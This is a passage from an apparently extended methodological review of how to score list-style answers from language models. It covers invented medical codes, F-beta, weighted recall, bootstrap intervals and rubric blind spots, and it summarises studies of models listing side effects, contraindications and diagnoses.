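| Marked terms | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End to end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Quoted terms | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

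Without retrieval, 10.9% to 19.3% of all codes and 19.5% to 55.0% of distinct codes did not exist. The share is higher among distinct codes because most invented codes appeared only a few times. For example, if one real code appears 90 times and ten invented codes appear once each, 10% of all codes are invented but 91% of distinct ones are. In one passage, Born and colleagues give the highest share among distinct codes as 52.5%, but their results table lists 55.0% for Sonnet in the end-to-end condition.

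Nearly all the non-existent codes were also malformed, meaning that they broke the rules for how a code is built. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which has to agree with the digits before it, and in most malformed codes it did not. Without retrieval, malformed codes made up 18.7% to 54.5% of distinct codes and 96% to 99% of non-existent ones. A program can therefore reject most invented codes by checking the format, without opening the catalog. According to the paper's conclusion, roughly a third of the erroneous codes were malformed, but that figure fits their average share of all distinct codes, 36%.

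Retired codes, which were once valid, made up another 3.6% to 4.7% of distinct codes without retrieval and about 0.6% with it. In the paper's conclusion, the figure is about 4.5% of erroneous codes, but the table gives retired codes as a share of the models' output. Retired codes must be largely separate from the non-existent codes, because malformed and retired codes add up to 23.3% of distinct codes for GPT-5.2 in the end-to-end condition, more than the 19.5% that did not exist.

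A code can also be real but come from another catalog or edition. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a catalog of laboratory tests, and some of them were right for the term. All three models used codes from national or company extensions of SNOMED CT. Before calling a code fabricated, the tester should search related catalogs and older releases.

Most of the wrong codes were real. The accuracy figures for marked terms make it possible to divide all the codes into three groups.

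| Marked terms | Correct code | Real but wrong code | Non-existent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Checking only whether each code exists would therefore have missed between two thirds and four fifths of the wrong codes. Some of the real but wrong codes may be acceptable, because they were about as likely to be broader than the reference code as narrower. The reference codes may also put the three models at a disadvantage, because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they used that system to revise the reference codes. The revision affects the accuracy figures but not the figures for nonexistent codes.

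Retrieval almost eliminated non-existent codes: Opus and Sonnet produced one each, and GPT-5.2 produced none. The answers were still unreliable, with precision of only 16% to 20%. It is unclear whether retrieval made them more accurate, because precision and recall were lower than in the quoted-terms condition, but the score for overlap between the coded passages and the reference was higher.

Retrieval can work better when the search finds the right codes. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose primary-care codes from search results. Most invented almost no codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8.

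## Scoring omissions and false entries separately

Matching gives the tester three counts for each answer: valid entries, omissions and false entries. F1 combines them into one number, so two models with opposite errors can get the same score. Suppose 40 items meet the condition. One model lists 20 of them and omits the other 20, with no false entries. Another lists all 40 but adds 40 false entries. Both have an F1 of 0.67.

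The same thing happens with real answers. In an example from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, a model was asked in which years the singer Dua Lipa's work was nominated for an MTV choreography award. It named two of the four years, with the right song for each. Its precision was 1.00, its recall 0.50 and its F1 again 0.67.

### Choosing beta

F-beta is a version of F1 that lets the tester state which error costs more:

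- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, the score is F1. A higher β gives recall more weight relative to precision. The table shows the score at three values of β for the example with 40 valid items.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
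| F-beta, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

People often describe a β of 2 as making recall twice as important as precision. For single errors the ratio is larger, which is easier to see when the formula uses counts:

- F-beta = (1 + β²) × valid entries ÷ ((1 + β²) × valid entries + β² × omissions + false entries)

With a β of 2, each omission adds as much to the denominator as four false entries. A tester who thinks that one missing drug is as bad as nine false ones would set β to 3.

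The choice of β also determines when a guess raises the expected score. If the rest of the answer stays the same, an extra entry does so whenever its chance of being valid is above F-beta ÷ (1 + β²). For the short list, this threshold is 0.33 under F1, 0.11 with a β of 2 and 0.67 with a β of 0.5. A developer who tunes a model for the highest F1 may therefore teach it to add entries that are more likely to be wrong than right.

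Whether that is acceptable depends on how the reader uses the list. A pharmacist who checks every entry against a patient's record can quickly delete a false drug but may never notice a missing one, so β should be above 1. A lawyer who copies a list of cases into a court filing without checking them needs a β below 1. The tester should choose β before seeing the results and report precision and recall beside the combined score.

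### Weighting omissions by severity

Plain recall treats a missed skin rash and a missed heart condition as equal. Weighted recall gives each reference item a weight:

- weighted recall = total weight of the reference items that the model listed ÷ total weight of all reference items

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical advice, uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harms. Suppose a reference list has six mild side effects, three moderate ones and one severe one, for a total weight of 54. An answer that leaves out only the severe effect has a plain recall of 0.90 and a weighted recall of 0.56. An answer that names only the moderate and severe effects has a plain recall of 0.40 and a weighted recall of 0.89.

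The weights in that test were chosen from many sets because they gave the most stable ranking of models. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A tester who borrows the weights should check whether the ranking changes under different weights.

A language model can also assign the weights. Jafari and colleagues had a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. That works for a biography, where the main facts of a life matter most. It is riskier for side effects, because a model can mistake a rare and dangerous effect for a minor detail, so clinicians should set those weights.

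Even with good weights, many small successes can offset one serious omission. With the weights above, 24 mild effects count as much as one severe effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical scoring methods, instead recommends capping the score of any answer with a safety-critical omission. The review cites a study in which models did well on administrative and communication criteria but frequently left out emergency referrals and warnings about unsafe treatments. A tester can get much of the same benefit without choosing a cap by reporting the share of answers that leave out at least one severe item.

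### False entries per answer and per entry

There are two ways to express how often a model adds false entries:

- false entries per answer = false entries ÷ answers
- false entries per entry = false entries ÷ all entries, which equals 1 − precision when the tester pools all answers

Suppose one model writes 5 entries per answer, of which 1 is false, and another writes 40, of which 4 are false. The second model's rate of false entries is half as high per entry (0.10 against 0.20) but four times as high per answer. Readers can use the rate per entry to judge how far to trust any one line. The rate per answer better measures workload or harm when each false entry has its own consequence, such as a phone call to a pharmacy or a drug that a doctor wrongly withholds.

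Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure in *RxScribe Bench*. They asked four models to transcribe 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India, three times each, into a form with fixed fields. They define a fabrication as a value that the prescription doesn't support. For the active ingredient, which the model usually has to work out from the brand name, only a wrong value counts as a fabrication.

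| Model | Fabrications per run | Of these, medication | False share of filled fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 2.28 | 0.74 | 8.75% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 8.91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.06 | 0.88 | 14.75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.69 | 0.92 | 16.38% |

GPT-5.6 had the second-lowest share of false fields but the most fabrications about medication, the kind most likely to harm a patient. Most of these were wrong active ingredients for real drugs. GPT-5.6 and Gemini had similar numbers of fabrications per run but very different shares of false fields, partly because an invented row in the medicine table counts as one fabrication, while each of its filled columns counts as a separate field.

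### Complete answers

Some lists are only useful if nothing is missing. A doctor who checks a new prescription for interactions needs to know every drug the patient takes, because a missing drug may be the one that interacts. The measure for such lists is the share of answers with no omissions. A stricter version also requires no false entries.

A model with high recall can still give few complete answers. If it lists each item with probability *r* and its omissions are independent, it lists all *n* items with probability *r*ⁿ. With 95% recall, 60% of answers are complete when the full list has 10 items, 36% when it has 20 and 13% when it has 40.

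Errors in real tests are rarely independent, so the formula can't replace counting the complete answers. With 20 items per question, an average recall of 0.95 could mean that every answer lacks exactly one item, so none is complete, or that 95% of answers are complete and the rest are blank.

The number of answers that score zero is also worth reporting, because an average doesn't show it. In the ListQA test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 of 0.35 when it answered from memory without extended reasoning. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that 39% of its answers scored zero, so the rest averaged about 0.57.

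### Recall within a fixed number of entries

A reader may have time for only the first 10 or 20 entries. Recall within *k* entries is the number of valid items among the first *k*, divided by the length of the reference list. Suppose two models each write 40 entries that include 18 of the 20 items on the reference list. If one model puts 15 of those items in its first 20 entries and the other puts 9, their recall within 20 entries is 0.75 and 0.45, although total recall is 0.90 for both.

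This measure suits lists that the model has ordered by importance or confidence, but makes no sense for an alphabetical list. As with any cap on entries, the tester should report the highest possible score beside the actual one.

The choice of *k*, the number of top-ranked suggestions considered, can determine whether one system appears better than another. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that looks for important facts missing from model-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. The system found 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on a model judge. When only the top suggestion was considered, the two systems did about equally well. Recall can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many omissions the summaries contained.

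### Averaging over questions or pooling items

Suppose a model finds 5 of 5 items for one question and 19 of 95 for another. The average of the two recalls, 1.00 and 0.20, is 0.60. If the tester instead pools the items from both questions, recall is 24 out of 100, or 0.24.

Averaging gives every question the same weight, so it estimates how well the model will do on the next question of this kind. Pooling gives every item the same weight, which is better when the lists feed into one product, such as a database of drugs from thousands of records, where each missing row matters about equally. Reporting both scores is useful because a few long lists can dominate a pooled score, so a large gap between the two usually means that the model does better on short lists or on long ones.

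Readers can't calculate an average F1 from the average precision and recall, so a report has to state whether it computed F1 before or after averaging. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.67, so their average F1 is also 0.67. But their average precision and average recall are both 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Somil and colleagues computed precision and recall for each run but published only the average F-score for overall correctness, so readers can't tell whether missing or wrong fields lowered a model's score.

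Testers also need a rule for scoring blank answers. If a question has valid items, a blank answer has a recall of 0, but its precision is undefined because it has no entries. If testers exclude blank answers when averaging precision, a model can raise its average by leaving hard questions blank.

Counting skipped fields changed the ranking in the prescription test. On fields that were hard to read, Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest score per field answered, 63.4%, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also skipped the most fields. When the researchers counted every skip as a miss, its score dropped to 48.1%, third behind Gemini's 51.0% and GPT-5.6's 49.2%. Counting skips as misses was fair because human annotators had been able to read all of these fields.

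### Confidence intervals

A test contains only a sample of the questions that people might ask, and another sample would give a different score. The tester can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap. For a test with 50 questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
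2. Calculate the measure, such as average recall, for the questions drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

To compare two models, the tester uses the same draw for both and records the difference each time. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the test does not clearly show a difference between the models.

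Testers should resample whole questions, not single items, because a model that knows a subject well will list most of the items for that question, and one that doesn't will tend to miss many of them together. Suppose 50 questions have 20 items each and average recall is 0.60. If the tester treats the 1,000 items as independent, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.63. If recall varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, the correct interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.68. Adding questions narrows the interval, but adding items to the same questions may narrow it very little.

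Resampling fails for errors that never occurred in the test. If none of the 50 answers left out a severe item, the omission rate will be 0% in every resample, so the interval will run from 0% to 0%. An exact binomial interval for 0 out of 50 has an upper limit of 7%, which is the figure to report. Neither method accounts for mistakes in the reference list or by the judge.

### Scores that miss omissions

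Scoring methods for long answers often measure only one of the two errors. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures only the precision of the claims in a model-written biography. A biography of one correct sentence gets a perfect score, while one with 50 correct claims and one mistake scores lower. FActScore is useful for finding false statements, but as a measure of overall quality it favors short, cautious answers.

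An early remedy was to set a target number of facts, *K*. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach in the following form:

- precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + unsupported claims)
- Recall@K = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if no claim has support

Recall@K counts any supported claim towards a target of *K*, so it doesn't measure omissions. If *K* is 20 and a patient asks for the side effects of radiotherapy, a model can reach a Recall@K of 1.00 with 20 true sentences about tiredness. Despite its name, the metric also doesn't measure recall within the first *k* entries.

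Later methods came closer to using a real reference list. According to Jafari and colleagues, some check whether the answer covers the subtopics of the question, while others, including their own, collect the expected facts from documents. Their method retrieves documents on the question, has a model extract the facts, and counts how many the answer covers.

On a set of questions that call for long answers, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for each reference fact and GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher, 44% against 43%, but its precision was much lower, 29% against 39%, a contrast that a single score would have hidden. The researchers conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. That holds for their other two sets of questions, but on this set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. All six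 are older or small models, so the comparison is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that discussion of clinical AI tools focuses almost entirely on false content, although omissions are harder to measure and reduce. Its authors know of no large study of the harm omissions cause.

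### Scores that miss fabrications

A rubric, which lists things that a good answer should contain or avoid, has the opposite weakness. It can catch an omission if the missing item is one of its criteria, but a false statement that nobody anticipated may not affect the score. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a widely used medical test from OpenAI, and each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points.

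In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in answers. They define hallucinations as responses that appear convincing but are factually incorrect, though their 13 error types also include omissions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Two other models decided which error types could apply to each answer, and another model inserted one error without changing the rest of the text. A program and a model judge then checked every altered answer. The grader scored the original and altered answers separately with the same rubric.

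Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 pairs of answers to find out whether the errors mattered. Two reviewers examined each pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs.

On all three tests, the most common result was that both versions got the same score.

| Test | Same score | Original scored higher | Altered answer scored higher |
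|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.7% | 31.1% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 76.6% | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 89.2% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

The paper also reports paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with each tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. The values were 0.60 for HealthBench, 0.54 for LiveMedBench and 0.52 for HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional has about 2 criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so its rubrics are less likely to cover the altered fact.

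Most questions had several altered answers, so the researchers sampled one pair per question. The 95% interval for the 57.7% figure is 53.1% to 62.2%. If they had treated all 1,921 HealthBench pairs as independent, the interval would have been about half as wide.

Results varied greatly by type of error. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs when the altered answer told a patient to wait instead of seeking care, and in 61% when it recommended a wrong treatment. The figure was only 20% for a wrong dose and 19% for invented evidence. Doctors who write a rubric can foresee that an answer should send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but they can't list every wrong dose or invented study a model might produce. When the altered answer omitted an important step, the original scored higher in only 34% of pairs, presumably because the rubric often had no criterion for that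 step.

When the researchers repeated part of the HealthBench test with two other graders, ties were still the most common result. Checking claims by web search worked better. In 380 pairs with tied scores, the search-based checker selected the planted error for checking in 89% of them and marked it as unsupported in 88% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. But it also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so it is unclear how many of these were false alarms.

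The experiment used planted errors, and models may make different ones on their own, but it still shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains nothing false. High recall on a list test is also weak evidence of this, because recall measures only how many of the items on the reference list appear in the answer. Precision accounts for false entries, since every entry without a match lowers it, even if nobody expected that entry.

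### Precision calculated after removing the false entries

Precision is informative only if the tester calculates it before removing the false entries. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, asked five chatbots in the spring of 2025 to list datasets for Alzheimer's research. Together, the chatbots produced 86 candidates. The researchers removed those that were unrelated to Alzheimer's, unfinished, outdated or only platforms that host other people's data, and the remaining 24 became the reference list.

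| Chatbot | Datasets found | Recall | Reported precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 100% | 0.909 |
| Perplexity | 8 of 24 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.500 |
| Gemini | 5 of 24 | 20.8% | 100% | 0.345 |
| Copilot | 5 of 24 | 20.8% | 100% | 0.345 |
| ChatGPT | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 100% | 0.154 |

Precision is 100% for every chatbot because the researchers had already removed the false entries. They acknowledge this and write that all five chatbots produced some, with ChatGPT and Gemini the worst. But someone who reads only the table would conclude that no chatbot made anything up. The F1 column adds no information either, because F1 depends only on recall when precision is 100%. If the 86 candidates were all different, only 28% were kept. The published figures don't show how many of the rejected ones came from each chatbot.

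The recall figures are probably too high as well, because the reference list contains only datasets that at least one chatbot found. Singhal and colleagues name seven datasets that no chatbot returned, including OASIS-3, a brain-imaging study with more than 1,000 participants. If all seven belong on the list, DeepSeek's recall falls from 83% to 65%.

The study did publish its counts, so readers can check its other statements. For example, according to the text, all the chatbots retrieved the five most-cited datasets, but the table shows that ChatGPT found only two datasets in total. The chatbots are long out of date, but the scoring mistake is easy to repeat with any model. A tester can avoid it by saving the raw answers and scoring them before anyone cleans them up.

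### What to report

A short table, like the one below for an imaginary test with 50 questions, is enough to show omissions and false entries separately. The tester should use the same matching rules to calculate recall and precision. If the tester adds an F-score for ranking, the report should state its β.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 50 questions, 1,000 reference items, 900 entries |
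| Recall, averaged over questions, with 95% interval | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.88) |
| Recall, pooled | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 |
| Answers that leave out a severe item | 6 of 50 |
| Answers with no omissions | 9 of 50 |
| Precision, averaged over questions, with 95% interval | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.93) |
| Precision, pooled, before anyone removes entries | 800 ÷ 900 = 0.89 |
| Entries without a match, by kind | 20 fabricated, 65 misplaced, 15 unlisted valid items |
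| False entries per answer, leaving aside unlisted valid items | 85 ÷ 50 = 1.7 |
| Blank, unreadable or cut-off answers | 1 blank, scored as recall 0 and left out of average precision |

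## Medical lists written from the model's own knowledge

When someone asks a chatbot for the side effects of a treatment or the possible causes of a symptom, the model often has to answer from its own knowledge rather than take the list from a source such as a patient's chart. In tests of this, models have usually left out a large share of the expected items, especially rare or dangerous ones. The share of false entries has varied much more, partly because researchers made their reference lists in very different ways.

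### Side effects of breast radiotherapy

Seah and colleagues tested seven models on 21 synthetic patient profiles, which look like short hospital records. Each profile has one version that mentions only "radiation" and another that adds the kind of treatment or the treated area, such as the chest wall and lymph nodes. The clinicians' reference list, based on consent forms, labels each side effect as common, uncommon, rare or extremely rare, and as short-term or long-term.

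The researchers asked for the list in four ways:

- **Open question:** the model lists "the short- and long-term side effects of the patient's radiation treatment".
- **Fixed number:** the request is the same, but for 20 to 30 effects.
- **Supplied list:** the model picks the relevant effects from the clinicians' full list of 31.
- **Supplied list, fixed number:** the model picks 20 to 30 effects from that list.

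The table gives precision, then recall. The figures for the fixed number are the results for the open question plus the published changes.

| Model | Open question | Fixed number | Supplied list | Supplied list, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.61 |
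| Phi-3-Medium | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.10 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.86 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.85 |

The two OpenAI models did best on the open question. For a patient with 25 valid side effects, GPT-5.3's scores correspond to a list of about 19 entries, 15 of them correct, that omits 10 valid side effects. The other five models are small and date from 2024, so GPT-5.3's results are the best indication here of how recent systems perform, though OpenAI has released newer models since.

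Some of the omissions may come from the reference list, which has separate items for "breast pain" and "breast discomfort/sensitivity". Many people would list these as one item. The model judge was o4-mini, which also graded its own answers. In a manual check of 30 examples, its decisions agreed with human judgments 96% of the time.

Asking for 20 to 30 effects lowered precision in every model without reliably raising recall. For the patient with 25 valid effects, Gemma's list would grow from about 8 entries to 24, but the number of correct entries would rise only from 6 to 7. GPT-5.3 would add about 6 entries without adding any correct ones. Only o4-mini clearly found more valid effects, and its precision fell by 0.20. A user who asks these models for a longer list will therefore get mostly false entries.

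### Rare and long-term effects

All seven models recalled common effects better than rare ones. The table shows the pattern for three of them.

| Recall by kind of effect | GPT-5.3 | o4-mini | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Uncommon | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Rare | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Extremely rare | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Short-term | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Long-term | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

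The OpenAI models did worst on rare effects and better on extremely rare ones. With only 31 effects in four groups, one or two effects can change a group's score a lot, so the difference may reflect which effects the clinicians put in each group.

These figures average all four ways of asking, including the two that showed the model the clinicians' list, so recall of rare effects was probably lower on the open question alone. GPT-5.3's overall recall, for example, was 0.60 on the open question and averaged about 0.73 across all four.

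The paper's abstract describes a systematic weakness on long-term effects, such as lymphedema (chronic swelling, often of the arm) and cancers caused by the radiation. The five small models did show this weakness, with recall 0.06 to 0.15 lower for long-term effects than for short-term ones, but the two OpenAI models had higher recall for long-term effects.

### Naming the treated area

The lists also changed when the profile named the treated area. Seah and colleagues calculated an overlap ratio by dividing the number of entries on both of a patient's lists by the number on at least one. The ratio ranged from 0.21 for LLaMA to 0.68 for Gemma and was 0.53 for GPT-5.3. Two lists of 20 entries with 14 in common have a ratio of 14 ÷ 26 = 0.54, so about three in ten of GPT-5.3's entries changed.

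Some of this change is right, since treating the lymph nodes, for example, raises the risk of arm swelling. The ratio doesn't distinguish such corrections from arbitrary changes, and the published accuracy figures don't compare the two versions. Rewording may also have lowered the ratio, since the paper describes matching by meaning only for comparisons with the reference list. The study therefore doesn't show whether naming the treated area makes the answers more accurate.

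### Supplying a list made by clinicians

Precision and recall both rose in every model when the researchers supplied the clinicians' list. LLaMA's precision rose from 0.15 to 0.87. GPT-5.3's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.87, so it could recognize many effects it had not listed unprompted.

Much of the gain in precision comes from the list itself. It has only 31 effects, and for most patients 20 to 30 of them apply. For a patient with 25 valid effects, a program that copied out the whole list would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.89. That equals o4-mini's F1 and is slightly higher than GPT-5.3's 0.88. The best models had a precision of at least 0.90, so they removed some effects that didn't apply, but they also removed valid ones. A hospital that already has a list of effects for each kind of treatment could give patients the whole list for their treatment, without using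 a model to choose from it.

Asking for 20 to 30 effects did less harm when the model had the list. It raised recall in six models and left GPT-5.3's almost unchanged, but Qwen's precision fell to 0.22. Even copying the whole list would give a precision of about 0.65 or more for most patients, so Qwen must have repeated entries or added effects not on the list.

### Drug benefits and contraindications

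One possible reason for missing risks is that general texts mention a drug's risks less often than its benefits. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested this with 574 drugs. For each one, they took three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take it) from PrimeKG, a large database that combines medical sources.

The researchers then looked for each condition in two kinds of general text, the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. Half of the search for abstracts used terms about harm, so that it would not favor papers about benefits. For 472 of the drugs, they also checked the official labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table covers these 472 drugs, with 1,416 facts of each kind.

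| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22.3% | 11.0% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 30.5% | 17.2% |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| The label's own section for that kind of fact | 19.1% | 2.6% |

The general texts included indications nearly twice as often as contraindications, while the whole label included both at almost the same rate. The comparison uses the same drugs on both sides, so the gap can't be due to famous drugs having longer articles. The gap in general texts also remained after the researchers accounted for the database listing about three times as many contraindications as indications.

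Models showed the same pattern as the general texts. Rayeed and colleagues asked five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, to pick the right condition from five options without any documents. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion), while accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%.

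A second test used wrong options closely related to the right answer and allowed the model to reply that it did not have enough information.

| Model | Indications correct | Contraindications correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% |

Granite scored low on contraindications mostly because it declined to answer, which it did for 67.5% of them. OLMo rarely declined and picked a wrong condition 64.0% of the time. The study had the models choose from a few options, which is usually easier than recalling conditions for a list. If they had written lists, Granite might have left out contraindications and OLMo might have included false ones. The models are small and old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how current systems would do.

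The texts may not explain the whole gap. When Wikipedia included the fact, the largest Qwen model got 84.2% of indications right but 40.0% of contraindications, although the second figure comes from only 40 questions. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a drug's uses appear near the top of articles and its warnings appear in long lists. They note that they could not see the models' training data, so the link between the texts and the models' errors is a correlation.

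Giving the three larger models in the table a passage that named the right condition raised their accuracy by 14.2 percentage points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. Replacing general text with a passage from the FDA label raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points when the label didn't.

Many of the "contraindications" in PrimeKG, the reference set, seem to be reasons for caution rather than outright bans, which affects all of these results. Of the sentences that named them, 82% to 83% were warnings or precautions, and only 10% to 11% said that a patient must not take the drug. The label's Contraindications section rarely mentioned them. Four people checked 50 conditions that the matching program had failed to find there, and in 45 of the 49 cases with a majority verdict, the condition was absent.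 A model that does not call such a condition a contraindication may therefore agree with the official label.

Someone who makes a reference list of a drug's risks from its label should read all of it, because most of these facts are in the warnings and the sections on particular groups of patients.

### Diagnoses in published hospital cases

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four models on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors discuss a difficult patient and the diagnoses they considered. Each model read only the patient's history, listed up to seven diagnoses, and then used a search tool to find a standard code for each one in the UMLS, a catalog of medical concepts.

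The reference set for a case combines the diagnoses from the published discussion with the final diagnosis. OpenAI's Codex converted these to UMLS codes once, before the test, and a program then compared the codes. The sets have 2 to 19 codes, with a median of 8.

Each model answered with and without extended reasoning at three temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). The table gives the lowest and highest scores across these six combinations. Precision is for a single list, and recall is for five separate lists combined.

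| Model | Precision of one list | Recall of five lists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

On average, a single list covered about a fifth of the reference codes, and five lists together covered about a third. The limit of seven diagnoses explains only part of the low recall, because it still allows a recall of 0.88 for a case with 8 codes.

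Extended reasoning raised precision in all 12 comparisons at the same temperature, but recall over five lists fell in 9 of them. The version with the highest precision, 0.27, had a recall of 0.29, while the version with the highest recall, 0.36, had a precision of 0.20. A tester who looked only at the quality of single lists would choose a version that finds fewer diagnoses over several attempts.

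Asking for more diagnoses didn't help either. In another experiment, the researchers showed each model its earlier lists and asked for a different but still plausible list. Compared with combining five independent lists, this lowered recall in seven of eight versions, by 7.9% on average across all eight. Precision fell in every version, including from 0.20 to 0.09 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash without extended reasoning.

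Some of the four fifths of diagnoses that counted as wrong may be reasonable ones that the doctors didn't mention, as Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge. Others may be the right disease under a broader or narrower code. None of the codes were invented, as can happen when models have no catalog to search, because each code had to exist in the catalog and appear in the model's search results.

The reference codes can also lower recall. For 148 of the 2,190 published terms, Codex kept more than one code, and the scoring expects all of them. A model that found only one suitable code would get partial credit. The scores are useful for comparing the four models under the same rules, but a doctor who compared the lists by meaning would probably give the lists higher scores.

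### Diagnoses for patients' own questions

People's descriptions of their own symptoms contain less information than hospital cases. The Green Shielding test by Li and colleagues uses 2,697 questions that patients sent to an online consultation service. Its reference sets list the plausible diagnoses that at least two of three models proposed, and mark which are highly likely and which are safety-critical, meaning serious enough for a doctor to consider ruling them out.

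Precision here is the share of a model's diagnoses that are in the plausible set. The other two measures are recall of the highly likely diagnoses and recall of the safety-critical ones.

| Source of the answer | Diagnoses per answer | Precision | Recall, highly likely | Recall, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 | 78.1% | 74.3% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 | 82.6% | 67.9% | 34.0% |
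| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.6 | 84.1% | 65.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 | 84.4% | 64.0% | 32.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 | 80.9% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| Doctors' original replies | 2.2 | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% |

About four fifths of the models' diagnoses were plausible, but GPT-5-mini, which had the highest recall, still named fewer than half of the safety-critical diagnoses. It also wrote the longest lists, and its precision was only 3 to 6 percentage points lower than the other models'. All five models are small or older, and larger ones may do better.

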